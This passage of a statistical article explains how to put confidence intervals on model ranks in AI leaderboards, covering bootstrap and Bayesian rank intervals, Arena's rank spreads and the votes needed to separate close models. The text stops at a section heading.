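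The filter that removes discordant orders is risky for a leaderboard. Its guarantee is 95% minus the chance that the observed order reverses more pairs of the true order than the budget allows, and that chance is large when models are nearly equal. With five nearly equal models, the observed order reverses five of the ten pairs on average. A filter that allowed two reversals, or 20% of the pairs, would keep the true order in only 12% of samples. The simulations of skewed data and football teams used budgets of 20% and 10%, respectively, which may be safe for well-separated populations. Chandra and Xie switched the filter off for the jokes, and it should also be off for a leaderboard with close scores.

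## Resampling or simulating the ranks directly

Most people who want an interval for a rank already have code that bootstraps the scores, so they extend it instead of starting from score differences. In each round, they resample the votes, refit the scores, sort the models and record each model's position. After a thousand or more rounds, they report the middle 95% of each model's positions, which is a percentile interval for its rank.

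For the five-model leaderboard this shortcut gives:

| Model | Share of redraws in first place | Average rank | Middle 95% of ranks | Marginal rank set from differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 1.2 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| B | 15% | 2.0 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| C | 0.7% | 3.2 | 2–4 | 1–4 |
| D | 0.2% | 3.6 | 2–4 | 2–4 |
| E | 0% | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |

The percentile intervals for A, B and C are shorter than the marginal sets. B's interval is even shorter than the 1–4 from uncorrected tests, because B falls to fourth only when C and D both overtake it in the same redraw, which happens about 2% of the time. Near ties, the percentile intervals have less than 95% coverage, so their shorter length is not an improvement there.

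### Why near ties break the percentile interval

The bootstrap works for a score because the redrawn scores scatter around the estimate much as the estimate scatters around the true score. But a rank depends on the gaps between scores, and the estimated gaps are biased. Chance pushes some estimates up and others down, so the estimates are more spread out than the true scores. Because the redraws start from these estimates, they carry over gaps that arose by chance as if they were real.

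The simplest example is two equally good models. Each would come out ahead half the time in a fresh collection of votes. But if the first model leads by z standard errors of the difference in the votes already collected, it stays ahead in a share Φ(z) of the redraws, where Φ is the normal distribution function. Because z is random, that share is equally likely to be any number between 0% and 100%. Collecting more votes doesn't change this, because the chance gap between the models and its standard error shrink at the same rate.

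The problem grows with the number of models. Suppose 50 models are so nearly equal that no realistic number of votes could order them, and their estimates are independent with equal standard errors. We measure all scores in standard errors from the average true score.

1. The largest of 50 normal errors is 2.25 on average, so the observed leader typically sits at 2.25. The other 49 estimates then average −0.05, with a standard deviation of about 0.93.
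2. In 95% of redraws, the leader's new score falls between 2.25 − 1.96 = 0.29 and 2.25 + 1.96 = 4.21.
3. The other models' scores get a second dose of noise, which raises their standard deviation to √(0.93² + 1²) = 1.37.
4. When the leader falls to 0.29, the share of the others above it is 1 − Φ((0.29 + 0.05)/1.37), or 40%. That is about 20 models, so the leader ranks 21st.
5. When the leader rises to 4.21, almost no other model is above it, so it ranks first.

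The leader's interval therefore runs from about 1 to 21. But the votes contain almost no information about the true order, so the observed leader's true rank is about equally likely to be any of the 50, and the interval contains it only 42% of the time. For a model chosen before the votes came in, coverage is about 75%, still far below 95%. Joint intervals for the differences would instead leave every model's set at 1–50 in about 95% of such samples.

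The pivot interval is worse. It would run from 2 × 1 − 21 = −19 to 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, and because ranks start at 1, it would include only first place for the leader.

### What the theory says

Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, worked out when bootstrap redraws reproduce the distribution of a model's estimated rank, meaning the positions the model would take if someone collected the data again. This distribution is a different target from the model's true rank, but the bootstrap can also fail to reproduce it. With a fixed number of models, the standard bootstrap succeeds in large samples only if the model's gap to every other model is large compared with the standard error. If some gaps are zero or about the size of the standard error, errors in the original estimates keep distorting the redraws, however large the sample.

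In one calculation, Hall and Miller take five tied populations and suppose that the first estimate is one standard error too high while the other four are exactly right. The first population's rank averages 1.95 in the redraws, with a variance of 1.4, whereas in repeated samples it would average 3, with a variance of 2. The redrawn ranks are therefore centred in the wrong place and vary too little. Hall and Miller describe such ranks as "anchored" to the observed order.

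The bootstrap is still partly informative in these cases. With five tied models, it correctly shows that each could appear in any of the five positions, but it gets the frequencies wrong, and percentile intervals depend on those frequencies. On long lists with many close scores, the interval lengths have the right order of magnitude but are off by a constant factor. The standard bootstrap also did well in a simulation of ten populations whose means were a tenth of a standard deviation apart, where its 90% intervals narrowed properly as the samples grew.

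*Simultaneous confidence intervals for ranks with application to ranking institutions* (Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet, 2021) examines a version of the shortcut meant to cover all the ranks at once. This version simulates new scores from the estimates and their standard errors instead of redrawing the data. With ten almost equal institutions, it needs a nominal level of 99.935% for its real coverage to be 95%, and with 30 institutions it needs about 99.999%. Estimating such extreme percentiles takes so many simulations that this correction becomes impractical beyond 30 to 50 institutions.

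### Redrawing fewer votes

The usual remedy is to draw fewer votes than the record contains. If each redraw uses m of the n votes, resampling adds more noise, so the chance gaps in the original estimates matter less. A model that leads by z standard errors stays ahead in a share Φ(z√(m/n)) of the redraws. For two equally strong models, this share approaches the correct 50% as m/n shrinks.

The cost is that real gaps also look smaller. Using 2,000 of the 20,000 votes in the five-model example has these effects:

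| Event | Redraws of 20,000 votes | Redraws of 2,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| B overtakes A (5-point gap) | 15% | 37% |
| E overtakes D (18-point gap) | 0.01% | 12% |

The larger figure for B is a reasonable precaution. But E's last place, which every joint method on differences establishes, now looks doubtful.

The result therefore depends on m, which in theory should grow with the sample while becoming a vanishing fraction of it. Hall and Miller show that, with few populations, the best m is proportional to √n, but the constant depends on unknown quantities. They therefore suggest choosing m so that the redraws give each pair's order about the right probability. These probabilities are also unknown, so their rule estimates them from the observed gaps, after dividing each gap by √(ln n) to allow for noise. With 8,000 votes per model, the divisor is 3.0, and D's lead over E counts as 1.2 standard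 errors instead of 3.7. Hall and Miller acknowledge that the divisor is partly arbitrary, because replacing n with a multiple of n would give a similar guarantee, but they found the choice of m fairly robust to such changes.

That guarantee also requires each gap to be either much larger than the standard error of the small redraws or much smaller than that of the full sample. In the example with 2,000 redrawn votes, these standard errors are 15.5 and 4.9 points. Half of the ten gaps lie between them, and those are the pairs a publisher most wants to rank.

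The size of the redraws made a large difference for a league table of 75 schools in New South Wales, ranked by the percentage of final exams in which their pupils earned a credit. Standard 95% bootstrap intervals covered more than 14 places on average. Hall and Miller's rule set the redraws at 35.5% of each school's exams, which lengthened the intervals by 58% on average, and the widest then covered 81% of the possible ranks. The schools' true ranks are unknown, so the argument for the longer intervals is theoretical.

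Another way out is to change the rank itself. Xie, Singh and Zhang (2009), in *Confidence Intervals for Population Ranks in the Presence of Ties*, warn that both bootstrap and Bayesian intervals can miss their intended coverage when populations are tied or nearly tied. They introduce a modified rank and a non-standard bootstrap to go with it. As Chandra and Xie describe the method, it replaces the all-or-nothing count of better models with

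smoothed rank of A = 1 + the sum, over the other models k, of G(score of k − score of A),

where G rises gradually from 0 to 1. A competitor slightly ahead of A adds a fraction to A's rank, so a small change in the scores no longer makes the rank jump. If G is symmetric, each of 50 equal models has a smoothed rank of 25.5. The method works with near ties, but the analyst has to choose how steeply G rises, much as the smaller bootstrap requires a choice of m. Xie and colleagues applied it to 79 health facilities for American veterans.

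### Posterior ranks

Bayesian analysts also simulate ranks, but they interpret the results differently. They start with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different true scores are before seeing the votes, and combine it with the votes to get a posterior distribution. They then repeatedly draw a full set of true scores from the posterior and rank the models by those scores.

*Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (Marshall and Spiegelhalter, 1998) explains the procedure with three invented clinics. Their success rates, with 95% intervals, are 4% (3–5%) for clinic A, 5% (3–7%) for B and 6% (3–10%) for C. The first of 10,000 draws gave simulated rates of 4.69%, 6.36% and 7.85%, so C ranked first. The second gave 4.01%, 5.71% and 5.00%, so B ranked first. Over all the draws, C ranked first in 70%, B in 21% and A in 9%.

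"C is 70% likely to be first" is a statement about these three clinics, given the data and the prior. If true success rates vary as the prior describes, about 70% of statements made with that confidence will be correct. Coverage is a stricter requirement because it has to hold for any set of true scores, including sets with near ties.

The difference matters most with a flat prior, which treats every possible score as equally plausible. The posterior draws are then the estimates plus normal noise, like the bootstrap's redraws. A flat prior for each score implies that two models are very unlikely to be close together, so it has the same trouble with near ties as the bootstrap. In the case of 50 nearly equal models, it gives the observed leader about a 26% chance of being the best, but the real chance is about 2%. For ordinary quantities such as scores, Bayesian and confidence intervals usually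 agree in large samples under any reasonable prior. Chandra and Xie point out that the theorem behind this agreement doesn't extend to ranks.

### Shrinkage

A better prior learns from the table how far apart the models tend to be. The usual choice is a multilevel model, which treats the true scores as draws from one normal distribution and estimates its mean and variance from the data. If the true scores have variance τ² and a model's standard error is s, then

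posterior score = w × estimate + (1 − w) × mean, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Shrinkage pulls every estimate towards the mean, and the least certain estimates move furthest, which can change the order. Suppose true scores average 1500 with a standard deviation of 10 points. A new model with an estimate of 1520 and a standard error of 11 points shrinks to 1509. Model A, with an estimate of 1512 and a standard error of 3.1, shrinks only to 1511 and now ranks above the new model.

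Shrinkage also tends to make ranks less certain, even though it makes the scores more accurate. If all the standard errors are equal, shrinkage multiplies every gap between scores by w but the standard errors by only √w, so each gap becomes smaller relative to its uncertainty.

This is the right correction for the 50 nearly equal models. Their estimates vary about as much as they would from noise alone, so τ² and w are close to zero, and the leader's chance of being best falls towards 2%. However, a few weak models can largely undo the correction. In the five-model leaderboard, the chance that A is better than B is 85% without shrinkage and 83% with it. Leaving out E, whose low score makes the models look widely spread, lowers the second figure to 79%. Shrinkage therefore does little to narrow the gaps between the leaders of a long leaderboard with many weak models, unless the prior allows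 for a cluster at the top.

### Clinics, surgeons and schools

Early tests of simulated ranks used league tables of public services. Marshall and Spiegelhalter applied their method to 52 British fertility clinics, using adjusted live birth rates from 25,730 treatments in 1994–95. The rates ranged from 4.9% to 23.7%, and 18 clinics had 95% intervals that excluded the national average. But they could confidently place only one clinic in the bottom quarter of the table and five in the top quarter.

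| Clinic | Live birth rate | Treatment cycles | What the simulated ranks show |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's College Hospital | 8.6% | 1,453 | Bottom quarter |
| Bourne Hall | 14.1% | 1,315 | 15th to 36th from the bottom |
| Newham General | 13.0% | 68 | 3rd from the bottom to 3rd from the top |
| Southmead General | 21.5% | 82 | Not certain to be in the top half |

Bourne Hall had nearly as many cycles as King's but a much wider range of ranks, because many other clinics had rates close to its own. Changes between years were just as hard to interpret. Sheffield's clinic fell 22 places when its birth rate dropped by 4.2 percentage points, a change that wasn't statistically significant.

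Marshall and Spiegelhalter's intervals have the weakness described above, and each covers only one clinic at a time. Valid sets would probably be wider, which strengthens the paper's main conclusion but makes its few confident placements, such as King's in the bottom quarter, less certain. Confirming those placements would require intervals for the differences between clinics. A multilevel model changed little here because most clinics had treated so many patients.

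Shrinkage mattered more in an earlier study, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's *League tables and their limitations* (1996), which examined 17 of the 87 heart surgeons in a published New York table. The surgeons' risk-adjusted death rates ranged from 1.0% to 5.5%. The simulated ranks placed five of the 17 confidently in the upper or lower half without shrinkage, but only two with it.

Critics of the New York table had noted that 46% of surgeons moved from one half of it to the other within a year, and blamed the risk adjustment. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter replied that such movement is inevitable when individuals perform at broadly similar levels. If all the surgeons had been equally good, about half would have switched.

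The same study also compared Scottish health boards by their teenage conception rates, and found that a board's median simulated rank didn't always match its observed rank. For schools, it used adjusted overlap intervals instead of simulated ranks. In a random sample of 75 schools and colleges out of 325, about two thirds of pairs couldn't be separated, even after adjusting exam results for pupils' earlier grades. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter concluded that such rankings can be used to choose schools for a closer look, but not to judge any individual school.

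### When each summary is still useful

A wide percentile interval is a quick warning that a rank is almost certainly uncertain, but the publisher should check the model's gaps to its neighbours before believing a narrow one. The percentile interval and the valid set will agree for a model like E, whose gaps to all the others are several standard errors wide.

Smaller redraws work best as a sensitivity check. Hall and Miller suggest reporting results for several resample sizes m when there are very many populations and no clear way to choose m. A conclusion that holds at 100%, 50% and 25% of the votes is more robust than one that holds only at 100%.

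Posterior probabilities are useful for decisions, provided the prior is realistic and published with them. A buyer who must pick a model today can't wait for enough data to establish which of two models is better. If A and B cost the same, an 83% chance that A is better is a good reason to pick A. It is a poor reason to pay much more for A, because a model can be very likely to rank first and still win barely more than half of its contests with the second-ranked model, as A does with B.

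The average rank is a reasonable way to sort a list when the vote counts are very uneven. If the prior is right, it has the smallest expected squared error of any single guess at the rank. It also moves poorly measured models towards the middle of the table instead of leaving them at the top or bottom by luck. In the five-model example, the averages of 3.2 for C and 3.6 for D show that the two are nearly level, which readers can't see from the raw ranks of 3 and 4.

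## Reading the ranks on published leaderboards

Computing a valid rank set requires the votes, or at least the covariances of the scores, but most readers have only the published table. On Arena's leaderboards, each row gives a position, a score with a margin, a number of votes and a range of positions called the rank spread. Arena computes the spread from the score intervals alone, so a reader can check it by counting.

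### From the optimistic rank to the rank spread

Arena used to print one rank per model, and several models could share it. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose entire score intervals lay above its own. LMArena calls this the "optimistic" rank and acknowledges that it favoured models with uncertain scores, such as new ones. A model with few votes has a wide interval, so fewer intervals lie entirely above it.

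The current rule probably dates from October or November 2025. LMArena's changelog has no entry for it, but the announcement names four contenders for first place, one of which joined the list on 3 October. Gemini 3 Pro, which joined on 18 November, is not among them.

Each model now has a unique raw rank and a rank spread with two ends:

best rank of M = 1 + the number of other models whose lower limit is above M's upper limit

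worst rank of M = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above M's lower limit

The best rank is the old optimistic rank. The worst rank is M's rank in the opposite case, where its true score is at the bottom of its interval and every other model's is at the top of its own.

LMArena's own formula omits the word "other". Taken literally, it would count M itself when computing the worst rank, because M's upper limit is always above its lower limit, so every spread would be one place too long. The published spreads leave M out. In mid-November 2026, for example, the leader of the text list had an interval that overlapped with two others, and its spread was 1–3.

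In the five-model example, no interval lies entirely above A's, so A's best rank is 1. The intervals of B and C reach above A's lower limit of 1506, but D's stops at 1505, so A's worst rank is 3. The same counting gives the other spreads:

| Model | Score interval | Rank under the earlier rule | Raw rank | Rank spread | Simultaneous rank set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1506 to 1518 | 1 | 1 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
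| B | 1501 to 1513 | 1 | 2 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| C | 1495 to 1507 | 1 | 3 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| D | 1493 to 1505 | 2 | 4 | 2–4 | 1–4 |
| E | 1475 to 1487 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under the earlier rule, D would have been ranked second, behind three joint leaders. The new rule is clearly better, because it shows the lowest rank a model could hold as well as the highest. But A's spread excludes fourth place, which the simultaneous rank set includes.

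### Overlapping spreads are not ties

LMArena also says that "two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap". This is wrong, as it is for rank sets. Models A and D have overlapping spreads, 1–3 and 2–4, but their score intervals don't overlap.

The remark is wrong in only one direction. Two models with overlapping score intervals always have overlapping spreads, so models with separate spreads also have separate score intervals. But spreads can overlap even when the score intervals don't, so a reader who finds overlapping spreads should compare the scores and margins instead.

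### What the spread guarantees

If every score interval contained its true score, every spread would contain its true rank. On a long list, at least one interval almost always misses its true score, so the reliability of the spreads depends on how rarely two intervals fail to overlap by chance.

With equal, independent errors, the overlap threshold of 2.77 standard errors of the difference stays the same however many models are on the list. The threshold that would keep the chance of any false separation at 5% rises with the number of models:

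| Number of equally good models | Threshold needed for all pairs jointly | Chance that at least one pair of score intervals separates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 2.73 | 4% |
| 6 | 2.85 | 6% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 15% |
| 20 | 3.54 | 38% |

The overlap rule is therefore much stricter than it needs to be for one pair chosen in advance, about right for five models and too lenient for ten. (In the five-model example, where the errors are negatively correlated, the chance is 9.5% instead of 4%.)

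Equally good models are the hardest case, and large groups of close models are common on real leaderboards. In mid-November, 20 models on Arena's text leaderboard scored between 1471 and 1480, most with margins of 4 to 6 points. If those 20 were equally good, most of their spreads would probably be right, but the chance that at least one was wrong would be far above 5%.

The same votes can also give different spreads depending on where the publisher sets the zero point. With E fixed at 1481, A, B, C and D would all have a spread of 1–4. With A fixed at 1512, the five spreads would be 1–2, 1–4, 2–4, 2–5 and 4–5. This probably matters little on Arena's text list, where a model with 153,897 votes has a margin of 2 points. That is roughly what its own votes imply, so any error shared by all the scores should be small.

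Arena could make its rank spreads valid for all models at once by widening the score intervals first, as the 2024 Chatbot Arena paper did. It doesn't seem to do this now. LMArena's announcement says that the intervals "remain unchanged" and mentions no correction for the number of models, and the printed margins also suggest there is none. Ai2's Molmo 2 8B has only 819 votes, which would give an ordinary 95% margin of about 24 points, or about 47 with a Bonferroni correction for 427 scores. Arena prints 21, slightly less than the ordinary margin, perhaps because ties reduce the scatter.

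We should therefore read a rank spread as a rough range with no stated coverage. It is neither a marginal nor a simultaneous rank set, although in the five-model example it happens to match the marginal sets.

### The text leaderboard in November 2026

These were the first ten models on Arena's overall text list in mid-November 2026, with names as on Arena's list of 18 November:

| Raw rank | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
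|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
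| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |
| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4–20 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 1497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4–21 |

Three models could be first. The top two are 4 points apart, and the margin of error on that gap is about 11 points if their errors are independent. Arena's summary of 22 November nevertheless highlights the leader as "7 points above rank 2", without giving a margin of error.

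LMArena's remark about ties works poorly for these ten models. Of their 45 pairs, 41 have overlapping rank spreads and would therefore count as tied, but 12 of those 41 have score intervals that don't overlap. For instance, the spreads of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 both include third place, although Carbon leads by 19 points and the lower end of its score interval is 3 points above the upper end of Opus's.

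The spreads at the top are also narrower than they would be with a full correction for multiple comparisons. If we assume independent errors and apply a Bonferroni correction for every pair on the list, Carbon's range grows from 1–3 to roughly 1–8, and Argon's grows to roughly 1–4. Argon, the runner-up, has the narrower range because it has nearly five times as many votes. We calculated these ranges from rounded margins, so they could be off by a place or two.

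A model's rank spread is wider where the list is crowded, even when its score is just as precise. Claude Fable 5, in fifth place, has a margin of 4 points and a spread of 8 positions. The model in 50th place has the same margin and more votes, but its spread runs from 29 to 61 because more models are within a few points of it.

Two models from Moonshot illustrate the effect of the rule change. Kimi K3 is in 20th place, with a score of 1487 ± 4 and a rank spread of 11–32. Kimi K3.1 Pro is in 24th, with a score of 1485 ± 10 and a rank spread of 9–50. The earlier rule would have ranked K3.1 Pro 9th and K3 11th, despite K3.1 Pro's lower score. The newer model had about a tenth of the votes, so its score was less certain and its spread reached a higher rank.

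Raw ranks near the bottom of the top ten changed within days. Gemini 3.8 Flash was one place above Muse Spark 1.3 in mid-November, one place below it on 18 November and above it again on 22 November, while neither score moved by more than about a point. Muse Wonder dropped from third to fourth when Google's Gemini 4 Neon joined the list, although Muse Wonder's score didn't fall. A company that announces third place can lose it when a competitor launches a model, without any new evidence about its own model.

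### Shorter lists and fewer votes

Arena also publishes lists for particular kinds of request, which use only part of the votes. In an extreme case, the mathematics list that Sargent and colleagues cite, the top five models have an average of 27 possible ranks each, compared with 6 on the text list.

A leader with few votes doesn't always have a wide spread. On one of Arena's narrower lists, the leader has only 605 votes and a margin of 25 points, but its spread is 1–3 because only two other models come close to its score of 1564. On another Arena list, the leader has 1,022 votes and a smaller margin of 19 points, but its spread is 1–13 because its rivals' scores are closer. The runner-up on that list, with a margin of 12 points, has a spread of 1–9.

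Eight models on that second list could be first. The eighth-place model has 1,945 votes and a rank spread of 1–26, and the earlier rule would have listed it as tied for first.

Dropping ties changes the scores more than the spreads. On Arena's version of the text list without tied votes, Claude Opus 4.7 is 31 points behind the leader instead of 25. The margins of error also grow, so its spread only moves from 3–14 to 4–13, and the top two models keep their spreads of 1–3. Spreads are therefore easier than scores to compare across lists with different tie rules.

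Arena also marks a model's score as "preliminary" if the company tested the model anonymously before releasing it, and keeps the tag until enough new votes come in. The tag matters because the spread covers only sampling error, and choosing which model to release can also bias the score.

### Ranks for one kind of prompt

Avelar Menendez and colleagues also applied their prompt-dependent scores to ten models from Arena's public set of about 140,000 votes. Here each model's score depends on ten prompt tags, such as code, mathematics and specificity, instead of prompt length. A prompt can have several tags. They drop ties and report marginal 95% rank sets.

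The table gives the estimated rank of five of the ten models on prompts with a single tag, with the rank set in brackets:

| Model | Code | Creativity | Specificity | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 3 (2–7) | 3 (2–9) | 3 (1–7) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 1 (1–2) | 1 (1) | 2 (1–7) |
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 4 (2–9) | 10 (6–10) | 1 (1–7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 7 (2–9) | 5 (2–9) | 4 (1–7) |
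| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 10 (10) | 8 (2–10) | 9 (7–10) |

Grok-4's rank set for specific prompts contains only first place, so the intervals place it above all nine competitors. The ten models and ten tags give 100 rank sets, and only two of them contain a single rank. Three contain all ten ranks, and the average set contains 6.75.

Avelar Menendez and colleagues conclude that a single global leaderboard is an inadequate summary because models specialise. Their rank sets support this for two models. Qwen-Max ranks between first and fourth on code but between sixth and tenth on specific prompts, and Grok-4's sets for the two don't overlap either. Each of the other eight models has at least one rank that lies in all ten of its sets. ChatGPT-4o, for example, could be third for every tag. These eight models may well specialise too, but the votes aren't enough to establish it.

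Even Grok-4's first place calls for some caution. Its confidence set is the most striking of 100 marginal sets, and up to five of those could be expected to miss their model's true rank.

A prompt with one tag is also somewhat artificial, since most real prompts have several. When the study combined six tags to represent complex coding tasks, Grok-4's confidence set moved from ranks 3–8 for the code tag alone to only rank 10. For a mixture of creative tags, the set contained only rank 1. These results assume that the tags' effects are additive, so the intervals don't account for any extra effect of a prompt being both complex and about code.

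### Raw ranks, spreads, tiers and partial orders

A publisher who has worked out which pairs are resolved still has to decide what to print. Here is the five-model leaderboard in four formats, with Arena's overlap rule deciding which pairs count as resolved:

| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Raw ranks | A, B, C, D, E |
| Rank spreads | A 1–3, B 1–4, C 1–4, D 2–4, E 5 |
| Tiers | A, B, C and D together, then E |
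| Partial order | A above D; A, B, C and D above E; no other claims |

**Raw ranks** are easy to read and sort by. They also help someone who must choose one model today, because the model with the highest score is usually the best guess. But they don't show uncertainty, and they are easily copied without the rest of the table. *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, reprints Arena's order of 8 April as a numbered list of names. Readers can see that one model is 13th and another 14th, but not whether the votes are sufficient to distinguish them.

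**Rank spreads** show the uncertainty in each rank and take only one column, so they work on a list of any length. They also stop a model with few votes from looking as well established as one with many. But a spread doesn't show which competitors account for it. D's spread of 2–4 means that one model is clearly better than D, but the reader has to go back to the scores to find out which. Publishers should state whether the confidence level applies to each model's range separately or to all the ranges together, since readers can't tell from the ranges themselves.

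Tiers are popular because they turn a long list into a few groups. They work well when the models fall into clusters. For example, Avelar Menendez and colleagues computed simultaneous confidence sets for the ranks of five older models, and the sets form clean tiers on prompts of 14 to 88 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). One version of GPT-4 is first and another second, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 share third and fourth, and Vicuna-7b is last.

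On most lists the clusters overlap. In the five-model example, the overlap rule can't separate A from B, or B from D, but it does separate A from D. If the publisher cuts the list only where every model above the cut is separated from every model below it, A and D must share a tier, and readers can't tell from the tiers that A is better than D. This strict version is useless on Arena's text list, because it allows no cut in the first 300 positions and the top tier would contain more than 300 models.

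Looser tiers avoid this, but their boundaries are arbitrary. Starting at the top and grouping A with every model not resolved from it gives {A, B, C}, {D}, {E}. Starting at the bottom and grouping models with D gives {A}, {B, C, D}, {E}. Both lists follow the same rule, but the first puts C above D, although they are 2 points apart, and the second puts them together. A company whose model is next to such a boundary could reasonably object.

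**Partial orders** include only the resolved pairs and leave the rest open. Avelar Menendez and colleagues favour them because a buyer can act on the established comparisons without accepting an arbitrary order for the others. They also work when the models can't be divided into tiers. On prompts of 240 to 351 tokens, Vicuna-7b could hold any of the five ranks, which rules out tiers, but a partial order can still show that the better version of GPT-4 ranks above both GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1.

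The resolved pairs can't contradict one another if the publisher uses one critical value throughout. The standard error of A's lead over C is never larger than the sum of the standard errors of A's lead over B and B's lead over C. So if A is resolved above B and B above C, A is also resolved above C. A diagram can therefore leave out the arrows that follow from others. The five resolved pairs in the example need only four arrows, because A above D and D above E already imply A above E.

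A partial order can be drawn as a readable diagram for ten models but not for 427, and it can't be used to sort a table. For a long list, the best compromise is probably to sort by score, print simultaneous rank sets beside the raw ranks, and let readers select a model to see which competitors are resolved above it, resolved below it or undecided. A developer who selects D would see A above it, E below it, and B and C undecided.

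## Settling a place: narrower questions, more votes and better-chosen votes

A publisher who wants to say more than "E is last" can ask a narrower question, collect more votes, or choose more carefully which votes to collect. A narrower question needs no new votes, so it makes sense to start there.

### Which models could be the best?

A buyer who needs one model mainly wants to know which is best. In the 1980s, the statistician Jason Hsu developed a method for answering this question called multiple comparisons with the best. It drops every model that trails the leader by more than a critical value times the standard error of the difference. The remaining set contains the best model with 95% probability.

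The critical value can be smaller than for a full set of ranks. If B is truly the best, the rule drops it by mistake only when another model's estimated score is too far above B's. Only four comparisons can cause this mistake, instead of ten, and only errors in one direction matter, because overestimating B does no harm. The same argument works for any of the five models, so we don't need to know which is best. When all pairs have equally many votes, the critical value is about 2.16, compared with 2.73 for simultaneous rank sets.

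The threshold is 10.6 points. B trails A by 5 points, so it stays in the set. C trails by 11, D by 13 and E by 31, so the method drops all three. The best model is therefore A or B, although the simultaneous sets do not settle the first four places. LMArena's rule, which counts a model as a contender for first place if its rank spread includes 1, would also keep C.

C misses the set by less than half a point. A Bonferroni correction for four one-sided comparisons has a critical value of 2.24 and a threshold of 11.01 points, which would barely keep C in the set. As with the stepwise methods, the publisher has to choose the version in advance.

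Hsu's method also limits how much a buyer could lose by choosing badly. For each model, it gives an interval for the model's score minus the highest score among the other four:

| Model | Score minus the best of the others |
|---|---|
| A | −5.6 to 15.6 |
| B | −15.6 to 5.6 |
| C | −21.6 to 0 |
| D | −23.6 to 0 |
| E | −41.6 to 0 |

A buyer who picks A can be 95% confident that no other model is more than 5.6 points better, which means none would win more than 50.8% of its contests with A. For most purposes that is enough to justify choosing A, even though it is still unclear from the votes whether A or B is first.

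Asking about one model's rank, rather than every model's, helps more on a long list. With 427 models, a Bonferroni correction for the 426 comparisons with one model gives a critical value of 3.7, against 5.0 for all pairs. Among the first ten models on Arena's mid-November list, the lower value leaves three candidates for first place: Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder. Claude Opus 5.5 trails Argon by 15 points, or about 3.8 standard errors, which just excludes it. The published margins are rounded, so exact ones could change this result. A rank set that holds for the whole table would still allow Opus first place.

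If several models tie for best, the 95% confidence level applies to each of them separately, so the set can leave out at least one of them more than 5% of the time.

### Which models are in the top k?

A company drawing up a shortlist may want to know which models are in the top three or top ten. *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models* (2024) treats this as a separate question and gives the example of medical diagnostics, where only a few top models matter.

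Simultaneous rank sets can already show whether a model is in the top k. Sargent and colleagues certify that a model is in the top k if the worst rank in its set is k or better, and that it is outside the top k if the best rank in its set is worse than k. All other models remain unresolved. These statements are right whenever the rank sets are, so they need no further correction. The guarantee also covers every k at once, so a publisher can choose k after seeing the results.

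In the five-model leaderboard, the confidence sets establish that A, B, C and D are the top four, though not in what order. For k = 1, 2 or 3, the sets exclude E from the top k and leave the other four unresolved. The difficulty of a top-k claim depends mostly on the score gap between places k and k + 1, which is 18 points for k = 4 but only 2 points for k = 3.

### How many votes it takes

The formula for standard errors also tells us how many votes a claim needs. In a balanced field of K models, the number of votes per pair is

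n = (8/K) × (173.7 × (c + z) / gap)²,

where c is the critical value and the gap is the true gap in points. Setting z to 0 gives an even chance of resolving the pair, and setting it to 0.84 gives an 80% chance. For A and B at the simultaneous level, c is 2.73 and the gap is 5 points, so an even chance takes about 14,400 votes per pair and an 80% chance about 24,600. Over all ten pairs, that is 144,000 or 246,000 votes, against the 20,000 collected so far.

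| Claim | Smallest gap involved | Votes per pair for an even chance of resolving it | Votes per pair for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top four (D above E) | 18 points | 1,100 | 1,900 |
| Top two (B above C) | 6 points | 10,000 | 17,100 |
| First place (A above B) | 5 points | 14,400 | 24,600 |
| Top three (C above D) | 2 points | 89,800 | 153,800 |

The number of votes needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples it. Asking a narrower question has a smaller effect. Establishing that A is the best model, without claiming anything about the other ranks, takes 9,000 votes per pair for a 50% chance of success and 17,400 for an 80% chance. A single test of A against B, planned in advance, takes 7,400 votes for a 50% chance and 15,200 for an 80% chance.

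These figures assume that the estimated gaps are correct. The 5-point gap between A and B has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the true gap could easily be half as large, and the publisher would then need four times as many votes. It is safer to plan for the smallest gap that would matter to a reader. With a 5-point gap, A wins 50.7% of its contests with B, and a publisher might reasonably decide that settling their order isn't worth collecting another 124,000 votes.

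Separating two models takes even more votes on a long list. With 427 models and a Bonferroni correction for all pairs, two models 5 points apart would each need roughly 240,000 votes for an even chance of being separated. In mid-November, no model in Arena's top ten had more than 84,375 votes.

### Where to put the new votes

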